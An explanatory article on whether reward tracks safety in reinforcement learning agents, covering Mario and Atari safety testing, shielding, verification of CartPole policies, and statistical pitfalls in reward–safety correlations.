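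To encourage safe behaviour, Tappler and colleagues trained further agents with a sparse reward, given only for a few events. The agent received 10 points for completing each of five segments of the level, 10 for a power-up and 1 for defeating an enemy. Each death still took away 25 points. Under the original reward, a few seconds of running could make up for a death, but now even two completed segments could not.

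The change mostly made the agents less safe. After 20,000 episodes, they had higher fail rates than equally trained agents with the original reward in every case except right-complex on the simple suite. The one local improvement was at the twelfth boundary state, where the sparse-reward version of right-complex behaved safely, while the version with the original reward had failed even after 80,000 episodes. At most other points, especially early in the level, the sparse-reward version did worse.

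Tappler and colleagues suggest that the agents had learned less. In the performance test, none came close to the benchmark unless the replayed run had already covered more than 280 steps, and training for 40,000 episodes instead of 20,000 made little difference. Discounting may have contributed. At a discount factor of 0.9, a 10-point segment bonus 40 steps away counts for only 0.15 points, so the agent had little to guide it towards the end of the level. A heavier penalty does little for an agent that has not learned to clear the pit. Ranking these agents by reward gave the same order as ranking them by safety.

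The second level of the game contains more boundary states than the first, and agents trained on it for 80,000 episodes failed considerably more often. The 2-moves agent again was the safest and earned the most reward, while the other two agents differed little from each other. Even the 2-moves agent failed almost every time at several boundary states.

The safest agent earned the most reward in three of four comparisons: the two stages of the first level, the sparse-reward agents, and the second level. Each comparison has only three agents, so even if reward and safety were unrelated, at least three matches would occur about one time in nine. Tappler and colleagues report one agent for each setting, so luck in training may have affected the order. The results support a tendency for safer agents to earn more reward within one game and one type of agent.

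More training does not reliably fix the remaining failures. In the performance test on the second level, 2-moves did better after 40,000 episodes than after 80,000. *Learning and Repair of Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies from Fuzz-Testing Data* (Tappler, Pferscher and colleagues, 2024) applied the same safety tests to another Mario level and to navigation tasks on grids, and reports that longer training alone did not produce safer policies. Targeted repair worked better. The researchers collected examples of safe play near the points where an agent had failed and trained it on those, which removed most of the unsafe behaviour the tests had detected.

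### Searching for failures directly

The boundary states belong to the level, so every agent can take the same tests. Another approach is to search for one agent's failures. *A Search-Based Testing Approach for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Zolfagharian, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2022) describes a genetic algorithm for this, called STARLA. It starts from episodes that the agent has played, alters and recombines them, and keeps those most likely to contain a failure, as estimated by a separate model trained on earlier episodes. To make this estimation easier, STARLA groups states in which the agent's own estimates of future reward are nearly equal. On two simple control tasks, it found significantly more failures than random testing did with the same number of episodes. Because the search is tailored to one agent's weaknesses, the number of failures it finds is less suitable for ranking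 several agents.

Zolfagharian and colleagues distinguish functional faults from reward faults. An episode has a functional fault if it breaks a requirement, whatever its reward, and a reward fault if its cumulative reward is below a set threshold. In their example, a car on a motorway gains a point for every time step above 60 miles per hour and loses one for every step below. Driving at 25 miles per hour throughout produces a reward fault, though the car may never hit anything. If the car speeds and collides just before the end, the episode has a functional fault despite its high cumulative reward. The researchers warn that relying on reward alone can miss functional faults, even when the reward includes a penalty for unsafe actions.

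Other testing tools still use reward as a guide, assuming that an agent is close to failing where it earns little. Lin, Meng and Zheng (2026), in *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, examined this assumption on four simulated tasks with agents that rarely fail. In 100,000 random tests, the agents failed 226 times at balancing a pole on a cart, 164 times at landing a spacecraft, 56 times at driving an underpowered car up a hill and 112 times at walking. These rates were low by design, because Lin and colleagues used only agents that failed at least once but fewer than 500 times.

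The researchers then counted how many tests each method needed, on average, to find the first failure. MDPFuzz, CureFuzz and QD rely mainly on reward, while the researchers' own method, Prior Random Testing, does not use it. Prior Random Testing starts with the starting conditions that a person would expect to be hardest, such as a high initial speed, and spreads the other tests evenly.

| Method | Pole on cart | Spacecraft | Car on hill | Walking |
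|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior Random Testing | 63 | 70 | 444 | 525 |
| Random testing | 492 | 533 | 2,177 | 1,261 |
| MDPFuzz | 2,341 | 616 | 96 | 1,268 |
| CureFuzz | 2,183 | 614 | 1,502 | 1,117 |
| QD | 1,617 | 567 | 656 | 1,789 |

The counts for MDPFuzz and CureFuzz leave out 2,000 preparatory runs, and some differences in the walking task could be due to chance. Even so, how well reward guides the search for failures depends on the task. In the pole task, every successful run earns exactly 500 points, so a near miss earns the same reward as an easy success, and all three reward-guided methods did worse than random testing. The spacecraft agent earned low rewards on some safe landings, which led the search away from failures. In the hill task, the failures were among starting points with low rewards, and MDPFuzz found them quickly. Some failures in the walking task were next to starting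 points with high rewards.

The pole task gives one point per step, so the 226 failures in 100,000 tests lower the mean return by at most about 1.1 points out of 500.

Kang and colleagues report that different fuzz testers found crashes from almost entirely different starting points, so no single search finds every failure. Random testing found more crashes than most of the specialised tools on the two simpler tasks, mainly because it could run more tests in the same time. To rule out impossible tests, Kang and colleagues counted a failure only if another, more reliable agent succeeded from the same start. The reference trace serves a similar purpose in the Mario study.

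Recent tools still measure failures separately. *Delta*, the method in *Learning from the Test* (2026), searches for crashes and hard-constraint violations in a separate phase from its search for suboptimal behaviour. *DreamTest* (2026) uses learned models of the environment to pick starting configurations likely to lead to failure, then measures the search's success by the number of new failures confirmed in the simulator.

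An evaluator with a complete model of the environment doesn't have to rely on sampling. In *Test Where Decisions Matter*, Pranger, Chockler and colleagues (2024) calculate for every state how much the choice of action can change the best achievable probability of staying safe. A state gets the highest score if one action keeps the agent safe and another makes a safety violation unavoidable. They check the policy's decisions in the highest-scoring states first, and consider both the worst and the best possible decisions in all the others. They then repeat the process with more states checked until they can prove every state safe or unsafe.

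Pranger and colleagues applied the method to two policies for a small grid with slippery tiles around a pool of lava. Both had trained on the same reward, +1 for reaching the goal and −1 for falling into the lava, but one had always started from the same place and the other from random places. After checking only 33 decisions of the fixed-start policy, they could classify all 196 states and found 51 unsafe, including any where no policy could guarantee safety. The random-start policy was safe in every state where safety was possible. They do not report returns for these two policies. But if an evaluator measured return only from the fixed starting place, a policy could earn full reward and still be unsafe in states it never reached from there.

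## Checking 43 safety properties in Atari games

The Mario study covers two levels of one game. In *Shielding Atari Games with Bounded Prescience*, Giacobbe, Hasanbeig and colleagues (2021) wrote 43 safety requirements, which they call properties, for about 30 Atari games. They then tested whether agents that other researchers had already trained, with the game score as the reward, met these requirements.

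### Writing the properties

The entire state of an Atari 2600 game fits into 128 bytes of memory, but Giacobbe and colleagues found those bytes hard to interpret, so they detected violations from what a player can see. For the most common property, not losing a life, their program checks the life counter. Other properties depend on the score. In Boxing, a player loses points only by being hit and is knocked out after 100 hits, so the program records a violation when the lost points add up to 100.

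Some properties required the program to read the screen. In Assault, the player shoots at alien ships with a gun that overheats if it fires too often. The player loses a life if the gun overheats or if they are hit, so the program cannot tell from the life counter which one happened. It has to check for pixels of particular colours in particular places. Giacobbe and colleagues say that this kind of labelling took the most work and is the most prone to mistakes.

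The properties differ greatly in difficulty. In Bowling, one property forbids missing all the pins and another forbids anything short of a strike. Giacobbe and colleagues call a property shallow if the player could always have avoided a violation by acting differently in the last 10 frames before it, about a sixth of a second. Overheating in Assault is shallow because the player can prevent it by not firing one frame before the gun would overheat.

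A property is minimal here if an agent must satisfy it to reach 10% of the human reference score. Hitting at least one pin in Bowling is a minimal property. It is not shallow, because the throw that causes a miss happens hundreds of frames before the ball misses.

Giacobbe and colleagues describe their choice of properties as "highly subjective". They also expected that satisfying them would help an agent score well. Properties chosen with less regard to the score might show a weaker relation between reward and safety.

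### Following each agent from 30 starts

An Atari game always responds to the same inputs in the same way, and the agents always choose the same action in the same situation, so only one run can follow from each starting state. Researchers often vary the starting state by letting the game run without input for a random number of frames, up to 30, before the agent takes over. Giacobbe and colleagues used 30 such starting states for each game, so 30 runs show everything the agent will do from those states. An agent satisfies a property only if none of the 30 runs violates it.

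For these starts, the result is exact rather than an estimate from a sample. It doesn't cover other common ways of adding variety, such as repeating the agent's previous action at random, which could take the agent into situations that none of the 30 runs reached.

To choose the agents, the researchers ranked 29 algorithms by the number of games in which each placed in the top five. They kept the leading algorithms that had trained agents available: A3C (2016), and Ape-X, IQN and Rainbow (all 2018). They added DQN (2015) for comparison. These agents were already a few years old in 2021.

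The counts vary within and between versions of the study. The 43-property version names five algorithms but reports results for seven, probably because it counts separate implementations of the same algorithm. It also gives the number of games as both 30 and 31. The conference version by Giacobbe and colleagues has 42 properties and six agents and no longer mentions Ape-X, while the code repository, *bounded-prescience*, refers to nine agents. The two versions agree on the main pattern, but exact figures from one do not apply to the other.

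Scores in different games are on different scales, so Giacobbe and colleagues converted them to

100 × (agent's score − random player's score)/(human score − random player's score).

A random player gets 0 and the human reference player gets 100. The agents played for at most five minutes, less than in the study that supplied the human scores, so a score of 100 here indicates better-than-human play.

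### What the agents satisfied

Checking 43 properties for each of seven algorithms gave 301 results, and the agent satisfied the property in 72 of them (24%). All the agents satisfied 4 of the properties and violated another 24. They differed on the other 15, satisfying the property in 44 of 105 results.

The share of safe runs rose with normalised reward, with a correlation of 0.69, about as strong as in the Mario study. Yet no algorithm reached a safety score of 50%. Choosing the agent with the highest reward would probably have yielded one of the safer agents, but that agent would still have violated most of the properties.

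Three of the four properties that every agent satisfied are minimal. Giacobbe and colleagues conclude that training for reward teaches an agent to make progress in the game, and that the agent learns the safety needed for progress as a side effect. The rewards do not fully specify any safety requirements beyond that. The conference version also supports this conclusion, but it uses a different definition of minimal. There, a property is minimal if agents acting at random satisfy it more than half the time, and all four properties meet that definition.

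How hard a property is for a human player to satisfy does not explain the agents' failures. Some agents never lost a life in certain games, while every agent overheated the gun in Assault. Agents trained with different implementations of DQN also differed noticeably in safety, so the algorithm's name does not reliably indicate how safe an agent is.

Many of the 24 universal failures are on properties that even a good player could violate. Losing one life in five minutes of play is enough to violate one such property, and another requires a strike every time, which few human bowlers would manage. The failures on shallow properties are stronger evidence against the agents, because avoiding them takes no planning.

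Most of the 301 checks by Giacobbe and colleagues ended with either all 30 runs safe or none, and only a few agents came close to satisfying a property that they violated. Similar results across the runs are not surprising, because their starts differ by at most half a second of waiting. Still, the results do not support the paper's conclusion that most agents satisfy "most of the safety properties most of the time" and that relatively rare violations remain, because a violation that occurs in all 30 runs is not rare.

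Giacobbe and colleagues base their explanation of the failures on this mistake. They suggest that training neglects rare bad outcomes because it maximises average reward. That cannot explain a violation that happens in every run, because its full effect shows up in the average. A better explanation is that many violations lose the agent few points. Giacobbe and colleagues tested this indirectly by preventing some of the violations.

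### Blocking unsafe actions

A shield checks the agent's actions and blocks those that would lead to a violation. Most earlier shields required a mathematical model of the environment. Giacobbe and colleagues needed only the emulator, the program that runs the games, because it can save a game, simulate some actions and return to the saved point.

Before each action, their shield simulates the next H steps with the agent in control. If no violation occurs, the shield allows the agent's action. Otherwise, it returns to the saved point and tries other sequences. It then picks the action that the agent ranks highest among those with at least one safe continuation of H steps. If none exists, the shield keeps the agent's original choice.

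The shield does not change the agent, and it adds little computation while the agent plays safely. In the worst case, however, it has to try every sequence of actions. An Atari game has up to 18 actions, so there are up to 18⁵, or about 1.9 million, sequences for H = 5. Each further step multiplies the number by 18, so the shield cannot search the hundreds of frames needed to prevent a missed throw in Bowling.

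With H = 5, the shield made every agent satisfy all the shallow properties. A conference poster by Giacobbe and colleagues lists four: overheating in Assault, stepping out of bounds in Double Dunk, running out of fuel in Gravitar, and surfacing too early in Seaquest. Without the shield, the average share of safe runs on these properties ranged from 5% to 86%. The shield helped much less with the other properties. With or without it, the DQN agent had no safe runs for 26 of the 43 properties, and the IQN agent had none for 21.

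Giacobbe and colleagues suggest that the violations persisted after training because the shielded agents earned "only marginally higher rewards on average". Suppose an agent in Assault scores 10,000 points on average, and 10,100 when a shield stops its gun from overheating. Learning not to overheat the gun would raise its reward by only 1%. If better aim would raise it by 20%, training will mostly improve the agent's aim. A developer who looks only at the score will also see almost no difference between an agent that overheats its gun and one that doesn't.

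This evidence is indirect. Giacobbe and colleagues do not say how large the marginal gain was. A shield can also lose points by blocking an action that would have scored. If it saved 500 points by preventing violations and lost 400 by interfering, the net gain of 100 would understate the points lost to violations. The average may also include games in which the shield prevented hardly any violations.

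### Newer agents on some of the same games

*Approximate Model-Based Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2023) used the safety labels for five of the games to test a newer algorithm, DreamerV3 (2023), along with IQN and Rainbow. DreamerV3 learns a model of the game and trains its policy inside it. The paper's shield uses this learned model, instead of the emulator, to simulate 512 possible continuations before each action. If fewer than about 99% are safe, a second policy, trained only to avoid violations, takes over.

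The table gives each agent's best score in a single episode, followed by its total number of violations during training.

| Game | DreamerV3 | DreamerV3 with shield | IQN | Rainbow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assault | 14,738 / 18,745 | 44,467 / 12,638 | 9,959 / 24,462 | 9,632 / 24,019 |
| Double Dunk | 24 / 877,499 | 24 / 66,248 | 24 / 188,363 | did not converge |
| Enduro | 2,369 / 167,933 | 2,367 / 132,147 | 2,375 / 129,012 | 2,383 / 108,000 |
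| Kung-Fu Master | 97,000 / 427,476 | 117,200 / 10,936 | 51,600 / 284,909 | 59,500 / 612,762 |
| Seaquest | 4,860 / 73,641 | 145,550 / 40,147 | 34,150 / 53,516 | 1,900 / 67,101 |

In Double Dunk, three agents reached the same best score, but one had 13 times as many violations as another. In Enduro, a racing game where the violation is a crash, the best scores were within 1% of each other, but DreamerV3 crashed 55% more often than Rainbow. In Kung-Fu Master, DreamerV3 scored nearly twice as much as IQN and had 50% more violations. In Assault, Enduro and Seaquest, however, the highest-scoring of the three agents without a shield had the fewest violations.

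These figures describe agents that were still learning. The violations come from 10 million training actions, including the agents' unskilled early play, while the score comes from one good episode. Goodall and Belardinelli also trained each agent only once, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

With the shield, the best score tripled in Assault and rose about thirtyfold in Seaquest, but hardly changed in Double Dunk and Enduro. This shield was active during training, so it could change what the agent learned, whereas Giacobbe and colleagues added theirs to agents that were already trained. Goodall and Belardinelli suggest that reward and safety happen to be well aligned in these games, but warn that this might not always be so.

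The Seaquest result, if it holds up, suggests that violations can also come from a failure to learn. Without a shield, DreamerV3 could have scored thirty times as much by playing more safely, but it did not learn how. In Double Dunk, by contrast, the best score did not reveal the violations. An agent can be unsafe because violations reduce its reward too little or because it failed to learn, but only the failure to learn is likely to show up as a low score.

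An earlier experiment gives reason for caution about Seaquest. In *Approximate Shielding of Atari Agents for Safe Exploration*, Goodall and Belardinelli (2023) trained the previous version, DreamerV2, once with a similar shield and once without. With the shield, violations in Seaquest fell by 69%, but the best score also fell, from 11,400 to 7,040. In Assault, violations fell by 27% and the best score rose from 34,753 to 57,504.

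### Shields during training and afterwards

Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, tested shields in small grid tasks and averaged the results over five training runs. In one task, the agent received a reward of 1 for reaching a goal and −1 for slipping into lava. Without a shield, it settled at a reasonable reward but kept falling into the lava throughout training. With a shield, it reached a high reward early and had few violations. In another task, the agent had to avoid an opponent patrolling a fixed route. Without a shield, its reward stayed low and the number of times it was caught kept growing.

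An agent that trains with a shield may depend on it. In *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2022) trained agents to play a two-player version of Snake. Shielded agents performed better during training in every experiment. But in most experiments, when the shield was removed after training, they behaved less safely than agents that had never had one.

A shielded agent never carries out the actions its shield blocks, so it never receives the negative reward that would teach it to avoid them. Könighofer and colleagues tried giving the agent a negative reward whenever the shield blocked an action, but the problem remained. They conclude that an agent trained with a shield still needs one after training. A high return earned with the shield active is therefore no evidence that the same policy is safe without it.

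## How to read a correlation between reward and safety

The Mario and Atari studies both reported a correlation of about 0.7 between reward and safety. Tappler and colleagues' coefficient was negative only because they compared reward with failures. Below, safety is the share of episodes or tests without a violation, so a positive coefficient means that agents with more reward tend to be safer.

### What a coefficient of 0.7 allows

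If the correlation between reward and safety is 0.7, a straight-line prediction from reward accounts for 49% of the variance in safety (0.7² = 0.49). But the standard deviation of the prediction error falls only to √0.51, or about 71%, of what it would be if we ignored reward and always guessed the average safety.

If reward and safety are jointly normal, meaning that every weighted sum of the two follows a bell curve, the coefficient also gives a forecast for a single agent. *Towards a universal representation of statistical dependence* (2023) sets out the formula. With both quantities measured in standard deviations from their means, it becomes

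safety = 0.7 × reward + error,

where the error has a standard deviation of 0.71. An agent two standard deviations above the mean in reward therefore has an expected safety 1.4 above the mean, and a 95% range from 0 to 2.8. Suppose the agents have an average violation rate of 40%, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The forecast for this outstanding agent is a violation rate of 26%, and anything from 12% to 40% would be unsurprising. It is very probably safer than the average agent, but it may still be far too dangerous to use.

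For two agents picked at random, the useful number is the chance that the one with more reward is also the safer one. Kendall's tau, written τ, is the share of pairs in which reward and safety agree on the order, minus the share in which they disagree. *The Bivariate Normal Copula* (2009) gives it as τ = (2/π) arcsin r for jointly normal quantities with correlation r. Without ties, the share of pairs in agreement is (1 + τ)/2, which equals

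1/2 + arcsin(r)/π.

When reward and safety correlate at r = 0.7, the agent with the higher reward is also the safer one in about 75% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance.

The 75% is an average over all pairs of agents, including those with very different rewards. If two agents differ in reward by two standard deviations, the one with the higher reward has a 92% chance of being safer. If they differ by 0.2 standard deviations, the chance is only 56%. Developers usually choose between agents with similar rewards, where reward is least helpful for judging which is safer.

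Reward is more useful for choosing among many agents. The highest-reward agent of 12 averages 1.63 standard deviations above the mean reward, so at a correlation of 0.7 its expected safety is 0.7 × 1.63 = 1.14 standard deviations above the mean. A developer who measured safety perfectly and picked the safest agent would average 1.63. Choosing by reward therefore yields 70% of the possible improvement without any safety tests.

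Violation rates are rarely normally distributed, because they cannot fall below zero and the rates of good agents cluster near it. Kendall's tau does not require a normal distribution, since an evaluator can calculate it by counting pairs. Among the five delivery robots in the first section, for example, nine of the ten pairs were in the expected order and one pair, D and E, was not, so τ = (9 − 1)/10 = 0.8.

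### How uncertain the coefficient is

A correlation coefficient calculated from a few agents is imprecise. The usual way to find a 95% confidence interval is to convert r to z = ½ ln[(1 + r)/(1 − r)], add and subtract 1.96/√(n − 3), where n is the number of independent agents, and convert the two results back to correlations. For r = 0.7 and n = 12, z is 0.867 and the margin is 0.653, which gives an interval from about 0.21 to 0.91. If two agents were picked at random, the one with the higher reward might therefore be the safer one anywhere from 57% to 86% of the time. With 100 agents, the interval would still run from 0.58 to 0.79.

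The formula requires independent agents, but checkpoints from one training run are not independent because they share a history. Any two quantities that both improve during training will be correlated across those checkpoints. Tappler and colleagues calculated their coefficient from 12 checkpoints (three action sets at four stages of training), but these apparently came from only three training runs. With n = 3, the formula gives no interval.

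Testing the same agents again does not add agents to the sample. If an evaluator scored 12 agents on three test suites each and treated the 36 results as independent, the confidence interval for the correlation would shrink to between 0.48 and 0.84, even though there would still be only 12 agents.

Giacobbe and colleagues do not say what counts as one data point in the Atari study, and the uncertainty in the correlation depends on this. If each point is one of the seven agents, the interval runs from −0.13 to 0.95, so the data are compatible with no relation. If each point is an agent's result on one property, there are 301 points and the interval looks narrow, but the points are not independent because they all come from the same seven agents.

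Too few test episodes make the correlation look weaker than it is. If an agent's true violation rate is 20%, its measured rate will vary by about 6 percentage points between samples of 50 episodes. If the agents' true rates also differ by about 6 points, half of the variation in the measured rates is noise, and a true correlation of 0.7 will appear as about 0.5.

### Weak and strong agents in one sample

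An untrained agent usually does everything badly. It earns little and runs into hazards, and some training improves both. A sample that includes such agents can have a high correlation even if reward says nothing about safety among the competent ones. These are invented figures:

| Agent | Training | Average return | Violation rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | brief | 10 | 66% |
| B | brief | 15 | 60% |
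| C | brief | 20 | 66% |
| D | full | 80 | 12% |
| E | full | 85 | 18% |
| F | full | 90 | 12% |

The correlation between return and safety is 0.99 across all six agents, but zero among the three fully trained agents and zero among the other three. The high coefficient only confirms that training helped, which the developer of agents D, E and F already knew.

This applies to the Mario study, whose coefficient covers agents from both early and late in training. Its test suites also differ in difficulty, and a harder suite lowers the reward and raises the fail rate of every agent tested on it. The Atari agents were all fully trained, so the problem is smaller there, though DQN is an older and weaker algorithm than the others.

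### Only the top scorers

Leaving out the weak agents lowers the coefficient, even if the relation between reward and safety is the same at every level. In these invented figures, the violation rate falls by roughly half a point for each extra point of return, with some scatter:

| Average return | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 60 | 70 | 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violation rate | 58% | 46% | 48% | 36% | 38% | 24% | 34% | 22% |

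The correlation between return and safety is 0.92 across all eight agents and 0.16 among the three with the highest returns. The scatter is as large among those three as elsewhere, but their returns differ much less. If reward and safety were jointly normal with a correlation of 0.7, the correlation would fall to 0.43 within the top quarter of agents by reward and to 0.37 within the top tenth.

A low coefficient among top scorers therefore does not prove that reward and safety are unrelated in general, but it is the right figure for a developer who will only deploy a top scorer. In the Atari study, Giacobbe and colleagues chose most of their agents from the leading algorithms of the 29 they ranked, so a sample of all 29 might have given a higher coefficient.

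Safety scores can also lack variation. In two tasks of *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, no method exceeded the cost budget at the easiest level, including PPO, a standard algorithm, which was trained without any constraint. If safety is measured by how far an agent exceeds the budget, every agent scores zero there, and the correlation is undefined because its formula divides by the spread of the scores, which is zero.

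### Groups with opposite trends

Pooling can even reverse the sign. In these invented figures, two training methods each produced three agents:

| Method | Average return | Violation rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 50% |
| 1 | 30 | 55% |
| 1 | 40 | 60% |
| 2 | 70 | 10% |
| 2 | 80 | 15% |
| 2 | 90 | 20% |

The correlation between return and safety is 0.87 across all six agents, but −1 within each method. The second method is the better choice because it has both higher return and better safety, but its agent with the highest return is also the least safe of its three.

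Malomgré and Simoens (2026), in *Alignment Flywheel-Guided Suppression Patching for Interactionless Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, report that the relationship between reward and violation rate differs between methods. They trained simulated robots partly on a reward learned from demonstrations, and lowered that reward around states that an automatic checker had flagged. For one version of this method, the violation rate was 19% among results with a reward between 500 and 1,000, and 64% among those between 2,500 and 3,500. For SAC, a standard algorithm, the rates in the same ranges were 81% and 79%. A single correlation coefficient for both methods would not show the steep rise in one of them.

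In the Mario study, the safest of the agents trained for 20,000 episodes earned the least reward, although the pooled correlation links higher reward with greater safety. In the Atari study, the relevant groups are the games, and an average over about 30 of them can hide some in which the higher-scoring agents are less safe. A very high normalised score in one game can also raise an agent's overall average.

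### Violations that cost reward by design

If the reward includes a penalty for violations, the scoring alone produces some correlation between reward and safety. The invented agents below complete their tasks about equally well. Each episode with a violation has only one, and it subtracts 100 points from the reward.

| Agent | Task points | Violation rate | Return after penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
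| A | 84 | 10% | 74 |
| B | 76 | 20% | 56 |
| C | 76 | 30% | 46 |
| D | 84 | 40% | 44 |

Task points are uncorrelated with safety, but the return after the penalty has a correlation of 0.94 with it. An evaluator who sees only the return can therefore use it to rank these agents by safety. But this correlation is not evidence that agents that are good at the task are also safe, and it would disappear if the reward did not include the penalty.

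In both game studies, the score is linked to the measure of safety. An agent that dies in the Mario tests loses points and the test ends, and the program in the Atari study detects some violations, such as the knock-out in Boxing, from the score. The link is stronger for the Atari study's minimal properties, because an agent that violates one has a low score by definition.

An evaluator can add a fixed penalty back to the return and recalculate the correlation. This does not work for an episode that ended early, since nobody knows what the agent would have earned if it had continued.

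### Comparing agents at equal return

Most of these problems are smaller if the evaluator compares only agents with about the same return. Differences in general competence then matter less, and any remaining difference in safety does not show up in the return.

Lim, Jeong and Lee (2026), in *Safe-Support Q-Learning*, compared reward with safety in CartPole, where an agent balances a pole on a cart for up to 500 points. The episode ends early if the pole tilts by more than 12 degrees or the cart leaves its track. CartPole has no separate safety requirement, so they counted an episode as unsafe if the pole ever tilted by more than 9 degrees.

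Their method starts with a controller that already keeps the pole within safe limits, and adds some randomness so that the controller tries different actions. The agent learns from this controller's experience or from recordings of safe episodes. During learning, the method lowers the estimated value of behaviour that departs from the safe example. The researchers compared the method with up to six other algorithms in six settings, with five training runs each.

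Lim and colleagues took results from every 100 training episodes, sorted them into bands by return, and compared the algorithms within each band. Their method had a lower share of unsafe episodes than the others in most bands. Near the maximum return of 500, it had the lowest share in almost every setting. Results were broadly similar for the largest tilt in each episode and the average tilt beyond 7 degrees.

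The top band of returns is the most informative. A pole that falls past 12 degrees has already passed 9, so at lower returns many of the unsafe episodes are the ones that ended in a fall. But an agent can let the pole swing to 10 degrees, recover and still collect all 500 points. The return gap for this violation is zero, so two agents with perfect returns can differ in how often they commit it.

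The lower bands are harder to interpret. A band around 200 points may contain half-trained agents from one algorithm and fully trained agents from another, and one training run may supply many of its results. Comparing agents at equal return also doesn't show whether an algorithm can reach a useful return. In two of the six settings, the method of Lim and colleagues looked safe but was overly cautious and performed poorly.

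The difference in violation rate can depend on the band. In Malomgré and Simoens's figures, the violation rate with the corrected reward was 62 percentage points lower than SAC's in the lower band, but only 15 points lower in the higher band. Their main checker flags states outside the range seen in the demonstrations, and they say that being outside this range does not establish that a state is unsafe.

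Shen compared three policies for language-model agents, all of which reached the minimum task goal in every attempt. Under restricted permissions, they completed the task safely in 91.7%, 72.9% and 25.0% of attempts. Because all three reached the goal equally often, a correlation between that rate and safety could not have shown which policy was safer.

If there are too few agents to fill the bands, an evaluator can pair each agent with the competing agent whose return is closest. *Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions* (Singh, Ghasemi and Crowley, 2026) did this in the survival game Craftax, where violations include killing harmless animals. Four training methods had the same trade-off between average return and average violations. When agents were paired at equal return, the methods differed in their worst episodes, so the comparison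 should cover more than the average violation rate.

### Calculating and reporting the correlation

1. Decide what one data point is. To learn whether reward can rank training methods, use one point per independently trained agent. To learn whether it can rank the checkpoints of one run, calculate a coefficient within each run and report them all. Several test suites on one agent are still one agent.
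2. Train each method several times with different seeds, the numbers that fix the random choices in training. Report how many runs there were, and plot them individually, because averages over seeds usually line up better than single agents do.
3. Measure return and violations in separate sets of episodes with the same starting conditions. Otherwise one unlucky death lowers the return and raises the violation rate at the same time. State whether the return includes a safety penalty, and give the coefficient without it if possible.
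4. Report Kendall's tau, along with the number of tied pairs. A tau of 0.49 corresponds to a Pearson coefficient of 0.7 for jointly normal quantities, so readers should not compare the two directly.
5. Give a 95% interval. Draw whole training runs at random, with replacement, until the new sample is as large as the original, and recalculate tau. Repeat this several thousand times and report the range of the middle 95% of the results. With fewer than about ten runs even this interval is unreliable, and the individual points are more informative.
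6. Plot the top scorers alone, for example the best quarter by return, chosen before anyone looks at their violations. Show each agent's violation rate with its own margin of error, on an axis that starts at zero.

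## Rare and severe violations that averages hide

A violation rate measured over a few hundred episodes can miss a failure that happens once in a million episodes, and it gives the same weight to a slight contact as to a disaster. Mean return is even less sensitive, because a few bad episodes hardly change an average over thousands of good ones.

### Following every possible episode

König, Marton and colleagues (2026), in *VESPA*, looked for rare failures without relying on sampled episodes. They used the pole-balancing task CartPole and counted only episode-ending failures as violations, so the reward of one point per step fully covers the safety requirement. They aimed to prove that an agent keeps the pole and cart within their limits for the first 200 steps from every possible start.

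Their policies are decision trees. A state in CartPole is four numbers: the cart's position and speed, and the pole's angle and turning speed. The tree compares one of these numbers with a threshold, then perhaps another, until it reaches an action, either a push to the left or to the right.

At the start of an episode, each of the four numbers lies between −0.05 and 0.05, so the possible starting states fill a four-dimensional box. The verifier, the program that looks for the proof, processes the whole box at once:

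1. It cuts the box along the tree's thresholds, so that the policy takes the same action everywhere within a piece.
2. It calculates where that action can take the states in each piece and encloses the result in a new box.
3. It checks whether any new box extends beyond the safe limits. If none does, it repeats the process with the new boxes.

If no box crosses the limits in 200 rounds, no starting state leads to a violation within 200 steps. The proof covers even starting states that no test would have sampled.

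König and colleagues trained 21 policies with VIPER, which makes a decision tree that imitates a neural network, and 32 with SYMPOL, which trains a decision tree directly. From each group they picked three policies with a mean return of at least 490 over 30 episodes. The verifier could not prove any of the six safe for 200 steps, and for one it got no further than step 27. All six passed a 10-step check, the length an earlier study had used.

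A policy can be safe even when the verifier fails to prove it. The boxes are slightly larger than the sets of states they enclose, so a box can cross the limit even though no real episode does. The excess is tiny in a single step, but it grows when a box just overlaps a threshold and the verifier has to follow an extra piece with a different action. König and colleagues examined 21 apparent violations by cutting the starting states behind each one into 16 smaller boxes. Sixteen of the violations no longer appeared at that step, so they were false alarms. The verifier also ran out of memory on some policies before it produced a result. The step counts may therefore understate how long the policies stay safe.

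However, some of the failures are real. The researchers simulated up to 100 million starting states and found that two of the six policies sometimes broke the limits before step 200. One of these policies failed from only 12 of the 100 million starting states. A test of 1,000 episodes has about a 1 in 8,300 chance of including such a failure.

A high mean return limits how often a policy can fail early, but it doesn't rule out early failures. An episode that fails by step 200 loses at least 300 of the 500 points, so a policy with a mean return of 496 can fail that early in at most 4/300, or about 1.3%, of its episodes. The 12 failures in 100 million are within this limit and lower the mean return by less than 0.0001 points.

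König and colleagues also conclude that return does not rank policies by safety. Their six policies are weak evidence for this, because the team chose them for their nearly equal returns.

### Repairing the policies

When the verifier finds an apparent violation, VESPA traces it back ten steps, to states where the policy may still have time to recover. It then trains the policy further, starting half of the episodes from these states. For comparison, König and colleagues ran the same procedure using only ordinary starting states. They repaired 24 CartPole policies, made up of two versions of each of 12 trees that act identically, and ran the training twice for each policy.

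| | Before repair | After repair, ordinary starts | After repair, VESPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean number of verified steps | 63.8 | at least 85.2 | at least 92.7 |
| Mean return | 496 | 477 | 423 |

The numbers of verified steps are lower bounds because the verifier ran out of memory in many runs, including 40 of the 48 with VESPA. No policy was verified for all 200 steps.

The policies seem to have become safer while earning less, but the added safety may not be the cause of the lower return. König and colleagues think the return probably dropped because training episodes in the repair ended at step 200, while the return counts 500 steps. The median return after VESPA was still 492, so a minority of policies accounts for most of the loss. An evaluator who had only the return would draw the wrong conclusion, because at a mean of 423 the bound allows up to 77/300 = 26% of episodes to fail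 by step 200, compared with 1.3% before the repair, even though the proofs now cover more steps.

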